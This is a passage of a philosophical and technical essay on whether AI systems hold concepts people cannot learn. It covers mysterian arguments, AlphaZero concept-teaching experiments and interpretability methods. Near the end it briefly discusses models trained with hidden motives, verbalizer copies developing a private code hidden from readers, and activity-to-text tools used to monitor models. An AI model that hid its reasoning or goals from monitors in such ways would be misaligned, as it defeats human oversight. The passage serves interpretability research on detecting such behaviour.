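At any moment, a network's internal state is a list of numbers, one for each unit. Any set of possible states defines a property, such as the set of states in which a signal linked to refusing a request is strong. Even a toy network with ten units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Each state can be in or out of a given set, so the network has 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 binary digits, so fewer than one property in eight million has a description that short.

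If a network's units can take any value on a continuous scale, some of its properties have no finite description. Each property corresponds to a set of the network's possible states. All finite descriptions could be put in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that the sets that can be formed from infinitely many states cannot. Real networks store numbers to limited precision, so all their properties have finite descriptions, though most are far too long to be useful.

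The mathematics is correct, but it shows very little about trained models, because it also applies to a row of ten light switches, which have no concepts. As Pierucci and colleagues accept, nearly all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that a network does not use, and only experiments can show whether it uses any for which people have no concept.

The infinite version is even less relevant. A trained network is a finite program, and that program is itself a finite description of any property the network responds to, so no real network could use a property that has no finite description. The program may be billions of numbers long and help nobody understand the property, but a shorter description may exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that networks handle new cases well to the extent that they have picked up structure in their training data, and structure makes a shorter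 description possible. Counting every possible set therefore greatly exaggerates how much of a useful model would be indescribable. A short description could still be baffling if it used unfamiliar terms.

### Finding a representation without reading it

*Xeno-Interpretability* gives only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. One is a model feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a misleading cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program. A person might call it "overturned expectation", but the feature could represent something more exact. Even then, it sounds like a concept that a person might learn from enough cases.

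Pierucci and colleagues suggest that interpretability research may keep finding familiar human concepts because many of its methods start with them. For example, to train a probe, a small program that looks for a concept in a network's activity, researchers need examples already labelled with that concept. This is a good reason not to read much into the lack of known xeno-representations so far, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

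Their more useful idea is to separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers would first look for a pattern of activity that recurs across many prompts, then alter it and check whether the model's behaviour changes in a specific way, compared with random alterations of the same size. They would repeat the test on fresh data, because anyone who searches through enough patterns will find a striking one by luck. Only then would they try to say what the pattern means. If it kept having the same effects but every description fitted badly, it would be a candidate for an untranslatable concept. Researchers could still monitor it or intervene on it without being able to name it.

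This separation matters even for familiar concepts. Menon and colleagues, whom *Xeno-Interpretability* also cites, studied features that a common tool, the sparse autoencoder, extracts from a network's activity. Some features matched readily interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed, so being able to label a feature did not show that the network was using it.

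The last step is the weakest, because a description can fail for reasons unrelated to human concepts. The double-pendulum variables, for example, would once have seemed good candidates for untranslatable concepts, but they were hard to interpret mostly because of how the researchers had trained the network.

Researchers would also find it hard to show that an uninterpreted pattern represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for a representation: the pattern carries information about some property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. Researchers can test the third by transplanting a pattern from one input to another and checking whether the model then misidentifies the second input. If they don't know what the pattern is about, they will see the output change but struggle to say whether the model has made a mistake.

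### Do separate machines arrive at the same concepts?

An uninterpreted pattern would be harder to dismiss as a quirk if it turned up in many separately trained networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which models tend towards one shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text.

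The evidence for this now looks weaker. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the usual similarity measures for model size and found much less evidence of overall convergence. Models still agreed about neighbours, meaning which items they represent as close to one another. Two maps of a city can likewise agree about which streets are next to each other even if one map is badly stretched. The researchers call their version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It supports the idea that networks learn some of the same similarities between things, which is a much weaker claim than that they all arrive at the same framework.

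Even complete convergence would not by itself make the machines' concepts human, because every network might find a distinction that helps to predict the data but that people have no concept for. Language models may also converge partly because they learn mostly from human writing, which gives them many human categories to begin with. Other machines have much less human material to learn from. An electronic nose, for example, registers chemicals as a pattern of responses across an array of gas sensors. Several networks trained on such readings could group chemicals in the same way, without those groups matching any human smell or word.

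Another, more reassuring hypothesis is that the features many networks share are especially likely to match activity in human brains. But matching brain activity doesn't necessarily mean matching a concept. People recognise faces easily without being able to say what their brains are measuring.

Agreement between a machine and people would help someone learn the machine's terms more than agreement among machines would. Kuhn thought that students learn words such as "planet" partly by learning to see which things belong together. If people and a machine already group many things the same way, a learner can start from those cases and work towards the unfamiliar ones. Having many identical machines to learn from would not make the task easier for a learner who shared very few of their groupings.

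## Are some true theories permanently beyond human minds?

People can learn some concepts that they cannot translate, as Kuhn learned Aristotle's, but only if their minds can grasp them. Since the 1970s several philosophers have argued that some true theories are probably beyond human minds, however good the teacher. Writers often call these philosophers the "new mysterians", a name that Owen Flanagan borrowed from the rock band Question Mark and the Mysterians.

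### Rats, monkeys and people

The general argument has three premises:

1. Human minds are finite, and evolution shaped them to deal with practical problems rather than to do science.
2. Other evolved minds cannot grasp some truths. A monkey, for example, will never have the concept of an electron.
3. The world does not depend on human minds, so nothing guarantees that people can understand all of it.

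If these are true, some truths probably lie beyond human minds as well.

The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrates the second premise with rats. A rat can learn quite complicated mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). It lacks the concept of a prime number, and more practice will not supply it. Chomsky divides the questions that puzzle people into *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, and *mysteries*, which they cannot. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, quote him as calling it a "truism" of biology that human minds have such limits.

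The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He argued that any finite thinking system has a structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. He called this *epistemic boundedness*, and he considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent. If he was right, AI systems have limits too, though they need not be the same as ours.

Thomas Nagel defended the third premise in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. He pointed out that some people can never conceive of things that others know about. Someone blind from birth can't imagine colours, and an adult with the mental age of a nine-year-old can't understand Maxwell's equations. Nagel saw no reason why the rest of humanity couldn't be similarly unable to conceive of things that some cleverer species knows about.

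This argument is hard to reject, but it establishes little. Nobody will ever know the position of every molecule in the Atlantic, so some truths are out of reach for uninteresting reasons. The argument doesn't show that any of the missing truths form a theory, or that some other mind could grasp that theory if people could not. Its defenders need a particular case to show that.

### McGinn on consciousness

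Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended far enough for it to understand the theory. The closure is relative if some other type of mind could understand the theory, and absolute if no possible mind could. Armadillos, for example, are only relatively closed to arithmetic. If people were closed to an AI system's theory, the closure would have to be relative, because the system must be able to use the theory.

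McGinn imagines a creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. (David Hume thought people were like this.) It could notice that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure and wonder why, but it would never arrive at the idea of molecules. The creature could therefore recognise a problem it could not solve.

McGinn thinks people can never understand how a brain produces conscious experience. He assumes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains it, but he argues that people can't find P by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.

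Through introspection, people can notice pains and colours, but not how these depend on the brain. People also seem unable to form concepts of experiences very different from their own, such as those a bat has when it navigates by echo. A general theory of how brains produce experience would have to cover bats, so it would be partly beyond human understanding even if people could explain their own experience.

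People who study the brain find things with shapes, sizes and positions, and McGinn cannot imagine any property of that kind that would explain why a brain is conscious. Scientists do infer things that nobody can see, but he thinks they do it by extending what they have seen, as when they conceive of molecules as very small objects. In his view, they also introduce only what they need to explain their observations. Because the physical events they observe in a brain all have physical explanations, they would never have a reason to introduce the property that explains consciousness.

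McGinn suspects that the missing theory is fairly simple, since consciousness seems to have appeared early in evolution, well before language. He writes that the problem is difficult because of its type rather than its size, and that descendants with much larger brains would still be stumped if they formed concepts in the same way. Fodor, summarising the position in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books), suggested that people may be "smart in the wrong way".

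McGinn's claim about inference is the most doubtful part of his case. The wavefunction of quantum mechanics, for example, is not a smaller version of anything physicists had seen. Researchers can also combine the two routes by recording people's brains while asking them what they experience, then looking for a theory that explains both the recordings and the answers. McGinn could say that such a theory would still leave everyone baffled, but then his case would rest on the bafflement. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, says McGinn acknowledges that the thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument.

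### Hard to picture or impossible to state?

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two problems. In *representational closure*, people cannot produce the true theory at all. In *psychological closure*, they may have the true theory but cannot grasp it intuitively. McGinn tries to establish representational closure, but his evidence consists largely of reports that the subject is bewildering, which could at most support psychological closure.

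People can reason correctly about things they don't intuitively understand. Mathematicians know that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, although they probably can't picture one the way they picture a cube. Physicists calculate correctly with particles that seem to be in two places at once. People have also understood false theories well, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, so a sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether a theory is true.

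Even psychological closure may be less permanent than it looks. Boudry and colleagues observe that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics for even the simplest result, while an expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before calculating it. Quantum mechanics is therefore intelligible to such experts by de Regt's test, even if they can't picture what it describes.

Vlerick and Boudry add in a footnote that they haven't shown human minds to be open to everything, only that McGinn's argument fails. Their distinction is less reassuring about a machine's theory than about quantum mechanics. People would not have access to a theory just because a machine had printed it out, any more than a rat gains access to prime numbers when somebody puts a textbook in its cage. Physicists can at least use quantum mechanics and decide which problems to apply it to. If only the machine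 could do those things with its theory, it would be odd to say that people could represent the theory but found it unintuitive.

### What language and tools add

Boudry and colleagues argue more broadly that mysterians underestimate people by considering one unaided brain at a time. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into something people can see. Written notation records what people can't hold in memory, and mathematics lets them reason about things they can't imagine. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the physicists who made the discovery understand it collectively.

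Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens find creatures whose brains evolved to deal with middle-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that these creatures will never understand curved space-time. Humans later did understand it, although their biology had hardly changed. Boudry and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the mysterians, who hold that some true theories are permanently beyond human minds. The mysterians would have to show that no possible combination of aids to human thinking could help.

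The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks the comparison with other animals fails for another reason. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of McGinn's book, Dennett points out that the monkey doesn't understand questions about electrons either, and so "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions about consciousness. To make closure convincing, he says, McGinn should produce a creature that definitely understands some question but definitely can't understand the answer.

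Nagel's example is close to a case of someone who can understand a question but none of its answer. An adult with the mental age of nine can ask why a compass needle points north but may never follow Maxwell's equations. Such a person could still understand that the earth is a big magnet, which is part of the answer. Most explanations come in simpler and fuller versions, so a full case is hard to find.

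If, as Dennett argues, creatures usually can't pose the questions they are unable to answer, people would not notice what they can't understand, just as monkeys don't notice that they can't understand electrons. His argument gives a reason to doubt that consciousness is beyond human understanding, but no reason to doubt that other things are. Dennett accepts that some phenomena could in principle defy human understanding forever.

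Dennett also argues that people can parse an endless variety of sentences, so they should be able to understand the ones that state the solution to a hard problem. But most mathematicians can parse a sentence about Mochizuki's Hodge theaters without knowing what it means. Dennett's later argument, in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), is better. He says language joins human brains together, so each person benefits from the thinking of all the others, including the dead. Many people today easily understand ideas that were unthinkable to the geniuses of their grandparents' generation. Rats and monkeys have nothing like this, so their limits are weak evidence about human limits.

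The physicist David Deutsch goes further in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any being can understand. He models this idea on the universal computer, which can simulate any other computer given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that all minds do nothing beyond computation, so an alien or an AI could surpass a person only in speed and memory, and people can make up the difference with computers and writing. In his view, rats lack this universal ability altogether, rather than having a slower version of it. Boudry and colleagues make a similar but milder comparison, likening other animals to adding machines.

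If Deutsch is right, nobody is closed to a theory in McGinn's sense. But the mathematics of universal computers shows only that a person with enough paper could carry out the steps of any program. The fastest checker took about three minutes to verify the Riemann proof. If it ran at a billion steps a second, a modest speed for a computer, a clerk doing one step a second would need more than 5,000 years to do the same work. The clerk's successors would finish knowing that the proof was correct, but they might have no idea why.

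Deutsch thinks understanding involves more than carrying out steps. He thinks people understand things by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that this ability has no limits either. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theory of computation. Extra memory outside the head may also not be enough. A person has to think about many parts of an explanation at once to see how they fit together, and writing them on paper doesn't increase the number they can keep in mind. Some explanations could therefore be too large for human minds, even if no idea is of the wrong type.

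### When no short theory exists

The counting argument that Pierucci and colleagues applied to the internal states of networks also shows how rarely data has a short description. Consider strings of 100 binary digits, or bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A description that saves at least ten bits has 90 bits or fewer, and there are only 2⁹¹ − 1 descriptions of that kind. Each one can specify only one string, so the share of strings that can be shortened by ten bits or more is less than

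2⁹¹/2¹⁰⁰ = 1/2⁹ = 1/512

The same fraction applies to all longer strings, so fewer than 1 string in 500 can be shortened by ten or more bits, whatever language the descriptions use and however intelligent the mind looking for them.

Scientific observations are evidently more compressible than typical strings, since Balmer's one-line formula describes a whole series of hydrogen lines. If they weren't, science would be impossible for people and machines alike. Some data that can't be compressed also has a good short theory. Nobody can shorten a record of a million coin tosses by much, but "the coin is fair and the tosses are independent" covers everything about it that we could expect a theory to explain.

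A more worrying case lies in between. Suppose the shortest adequate theory of some subject were a billion bits long. That is about 125 thick books of a million characters each, with no repetition, so any summary would leave out something that mattered. A machine could easily store and use the theory. People could divide the books among themselves, as physicists divide the work on the Higgs boson. But if every prediction depended on all 125 books together, nobody could see even roughly what followed from the theory, and it would fail de Regt's test even if each of its concepts were familiar.

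Nobody knows whether any real subject is like this. The length of a machine's output is poor evidence, because a shorter version may exist, as the shortened Riemann proof showed. The digits of π look random, but a short program produces them. Somebody who did not know about π could study a million of its digits and reasonably conclude that they had no short theory. Proving that no shorter version exists is harder still. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent formal system has a limit such that it can't prove of any particular string that its shortest description is longer than that limit.

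Some theories are short but still give no quick way to work out what will happen. In 1981 the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram tried out a family of very simple programs, each of which uses a fixed rule to colour a row of cells black or white based on the row above. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if its upper-left neighbour is black or if at least one of the cells directly above and to the upper right is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern, much of which looks random.

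In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls such behaviour *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method of predicting what the system will do takes much less work than going through its steps. He argues that AI is subject to the same limit. In one test, he trained a neural network with 59 layers on 32 million examples of how patterns of this general kind develop. It usually continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only vaguely right. The network was tiny, with about 800,000 parameters, so the test is weak evidence about what AI can do. Wolfram relies mainly on a general principle that nearly all complicated processes are computations of equal sophistication. This principle is a bold conjecture. Computer scientists have proved that some computations can't be shortened much, but not that most natural processes are among them.

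Irreducibility doesn't put a theory beyond human minds. A person can learn rule 30 in a minute and explain why each cell has its colour. But people can't predict its distant steps without working through the earlier ones, and if Wolfram is right, neither can machines, although they can go through many more steps. He adds that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that can be predicted with limited effort, and that scientists mostly study those. A subject could then have a short theory for some questions and none for others, for people and machines alike. In Scientific American's *Is science infinite*, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that science may run up against the limits of human brains, but also that perhaps neither brains nor electronic machines can ever know everything about themselves.

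### What would count as evidence of closure?

Long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that humans can never solve it, as McGinn admits. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a problem is beyond human minds, and a 50 per cent chance that a problem within their reach would still be unsolved after a century of work. A hundred years of failure should then raise the 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent. In practice it should count for less, because philosophers choose their examples from problems that are still unsolved.

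Repeated failure to understand something would be stronger evidence of closure if a theory explained the failure. Inventors failed for centuries to build perpetual-motion machines, and each could blame the particular design until physicists discovered that energy is conserved. A comparable case for closure would need to explain how people form concepts and why some theory can't be built from them. McGinn tried this with his claims about perception. He later proposed that people understand things only by breaking them down into elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness can't be understood that way. Boudry and colleagues consider this speculative. They also find it paradoxical, because to show that human minds are unsuited to the explanation of consciousness, McGinn has to know a good deal about an explanation that he says nobody can have.

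Because people understand prime numbers, they can show that rats cannot learn the prime-number maze. Nobody has been able to show a human limit in this way. An AI system with a successful theory could change this. If other machines could learn the theory from it, as in the flame controller example, people would know there was something to learn. McGinn could only assume this about consciousness.

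If people kept studying the theory and slowly improved, they would be in what Boudry and colleagues call a swamp, where progress takes more and more effort but never stops. If they did no better than guessing for years, whatever the notation or teaching method, while machines kept learning the theory, that would look more like a wall. Even then, someone might find a better method. Boudry and colleagues ask mysterians to rule out every possible aid, which no experiment can do.

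Psychologists could test for a limit on how much of a theory people can hold in mind at once. They might find, for instance, that people fail whenever a theory requires them to track more than a handful of quantities, and succeed when a new notation reduces the number. McGinn's proposed limit, on which concepts people can form, would be much harder to establish, because nobody yet has a good enough theory of what those concepts are.

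## Can people learn the concepts that machines use?

Researchers can extract a concept from a machine and try to teach it to someone, even without a theory of which concepts people can form. Chess suits such experiments because programs have been stronger than the best people since the late 1990s, top grandmasters know most of what humans have worked out about the game, and researchers can use a set of puzzles to test whether a lesson has worked.

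### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) still found many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that human players did not have.

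AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and proposes moves, with a search that tries out continuations. For any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse lines that it rejects. If some concept lies behind the preferred line, a pattern in the network's activity should be stronger along that line than along the others. The activity of one layer of the network after each move is a list of numbers, *z*⁺ for the preferred line and *z*⁻ for a rejected one. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights, *v*, such that

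*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every move, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which leaves most of them at zero. Each *v* is a candidate concept. To avoid finding only the basics, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale that rates chess players, disagreed about the best move.

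Most of the candidates were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. First they tested whether another machine could learn each concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Then they tested for novelty by running AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

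The human pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, without any name or explanation for the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
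|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

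Schut and colleagues can describe the concept only loosely, as a way of exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, and they admit that it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster may have learned from examples to use an idea that nobody can define, much as Kuhn thought students learn scientific terms.

The study is too small to prove this. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times the standard error. But eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three times the standard error. The gain probably wasn't luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure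 suggests.

The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although Schut and colleagues had made that comparison with the machine pupils. The grandmasters might just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for ideas that aren't obvious.

Even a much larger study of this kind could not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the filters favoured concepts that can be taught. Four puzzles per concept are also too few to show whether the five concepts on which the grandmasters failed to improve were too hard for them.

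Machines may use many concepts that people have yet to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. Accuracy could also fall because layers close to the choice of a move drop information that the network no longer needs.

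### What Go players learned

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, although nobody planned it as an experiment. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016, and professionals have since trained with programs stronger than any human. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one of these programs to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play.

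Professional Go players may have improved by copying programs. Choi, Kang and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves by 1,242 professionals and found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, where players can memorise a program's openings. But memorising only helps until the opponent plays a different move. Henrik Karlsson, in his essay *After AI beat them, professional Go players got better and more creative* (2024), reports an estimate by Shin and colleagues that about 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program, and the other 60 per cent from moves that differed from the program's choice. Karlsson adds that the improvement came after the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that let players see how it rated the alternatives to each move, rather than straight after AlphaGo's victory.

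So players seem to have gained some judgement as well as a stock of moves. Judging a position without calculating everything is also roughly what de Regt's test of intelligibility requires. But better play doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain a particular move. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, say that nobody yet understands the general idea behind AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee. The evidence also shares a weakness with the chess study, because players were assessed by the same kind of program they had learned from. This matters less in Go than it would in science, because the programs' way of judging positions has been shown to win games.

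### New words for machine concepts

Players can learn from examples without talking about what they have learned, but scientists need to discuss their concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for the concepts that machines use. Researchers once found a unit in a network whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Because the word "sentiment" is familiar, people may assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs, and a new word would remind them that it probably isn't.

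Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe a machine's concept at length in words they already have, but they point out that someone who had to describe a house every time would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This is a good argument for the convenience of having a word for a concept, but it does not show that any machine concept is untranslatable in Kuhn's sense.

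They also suggest a way to create such words. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it. Researchers add a new word and adjust only its numbers until a request containing it produces the right kind of answer. Most of their first demonstrations taught human ideas to the model, but one tried to capture the model's own idea of a good answer. They had Google's Gemma model score its own answers and trained a word to stand for the kind it scored highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" of that kind, the average score was 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not". The difference is small, and people still had to read the answers to guess Gemma's standard.

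Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple ideas, such as flattery and short answers, and then asked Gemma what the words meant. To check its replies, they put each one into the request in place of the new word and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual style and the training examples it closed. On average, the new words themselves closed 92 per cent of the gap. Longer descriptions, which a second model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83 per cent, and the first synonym that Gemma offered closed only 25 per cent.

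One odd synonym was "lack", which Gemma suggested as a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the replies of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because the models respond to them in a way that people would not expect.

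None of this shows people learning a machine's concept. The researchers chose the seven ideas, and no human learners took part. Ordinary language may also work as well as a new word when the idea is familiar. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) reports a small test of two new words. For short answers, plain instructions closed 94.8 per cent of the gap, against 95.5 per cent for the new word. For answers suited to children, plain instructions did better, closing 85.7 per cent against 69.2 per cent. A more informative test would use concepts that nobody has described well, such as AlphaZero's chess concepts, and measure whether new words help people to learn and discuss them.

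### From a network to a formula

When what a network has learned concerns measurable quantities, people may be able to write it as a formula. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, tried this with the solar system, training a network on 30 years of data on the motions of the sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, one part of the network calculated a quantity that served as the force between them. The network then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by the body's mass to get its acceleration. The researchers did not supply the masses, so the network had to estimate those too.

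The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The program starts with simple expressions, changes and combines the best of them, and favours formulas that are both accurate and short. Applied to the network's forces, it found

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

which is Newton's law of gravitation (*r* is the distance between the two bodies, and *G* is a constant).

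Lemos and colleagues helped their network a good deal by building in Newton's second and third laws and assuming that physics works the same way in every place and direction. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated planets had no such structure, and when they searched for a formula to fit its forces in a similar way, the result was nonsense. Formula fitting worked on the solar-system network partly because physicists knew there should be a force and had designed the network to represent it. In a science whose basic quantities are unknown, researchers might not know what the network should represent.

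A formula may also describe the world better than it describes the network. The machine-found formula for clumps of dark matter came from a network in this way, and it predicted cases unlike the training data better than the network did. This is a success for a physicist, but the formula can mislead someone who wants to know why the network gives a particular answer, because it is wrong about the network wherever the two disagree. Similarly, the short version of the Riemann proof establishes the same theorems as the original without preserving every step.

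### Turning a model's activity into text

Much of what a language model computes has no obvious formula, so some researchers try to translate it into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they are studying. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation (the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at one point in a text) and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make these estimates as close as possible to the original numbers.

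They score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

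In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this affected the ending, the researchers replaced the rabbit, habit and carrots in the description with a mouse, a house and cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

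Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The agent succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. The method takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation.

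Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The shift was partly a matter of urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had also turned away from ambitious reverse engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

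### Is the explanation true to the model?

A fluent description can be false or leave out whatever people have no words for. Researchers use several checks for falsehood, but each misses something.

The reconstruction score rewards descriptions that help the second copy recover the numbers, whether or not those descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong. When the model processes a passage about a dynasty, for example, the description might mention a king who does not appear in the passage. The researchers can catch this error by reading the passage, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. They therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and try to confirm them by other methods.

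The two copies could also develop a private code, in which a phrase means one thing to them and another to a human reader. The reconstruction score does not prevent this. The early training on ordinary summaries and a penalty for large changes in style seem to keep the text readable, but the "lack" example shows that a readable word can affect a model in ways that have little to do with its usual meaning. Researchers can test for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions. If the reconstructor does much worse with a paraphrase that means the same to people, the original wording contained information that they could not see.

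Editing a description and watching the model's behaviour, as in the rabbit example, gives better evidence that the words are connected to what the model does. But changing the rhyme supports only the part of the description about the rhyme. The same description also included the false claim that the text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket".

Finding out what a description leaves out is harder. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20 to 40 per cent of the variation is missing. Some of that may be noise or detail that would take too long to write down, and some may involve concepts that people lack. We can't tell these apart from the score, and because all variation is weighted equally, a small missing part could have a large effect on behaviour. In the tests of new words, Hewitt and colleagues could see an omission because they already knew the concept. One of their words made Gemma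 use "like" very often and fully matched the training examples, but its long description closed only 32 per cent of the gap.

To look for an unknown concept, researchers could describe the model's activity in words, rebuild the activity from that description, and substitute the rebuilt version to see what the model can no longer do. If the model kept most of its abilities but lost one, and better descriptions never restored it, that ability might depend on a concept that has no words yet. People might still be able to learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters seem to have done.

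## Is predictive success a reason to believe a theory nobody understands?

People who can't learn a machine's concepts can still compare its predictions with measurements. If a human theory's predictions kept coming true, even for phenomena that nobody used in building it, many philosophers would count this as evidence that the theory was close to the truth. It is less clear what the same success shows about a theory that exists only inside a neural network, because a network can learn to predict well in ways that have little to do with truth.

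### The no-miracles argument

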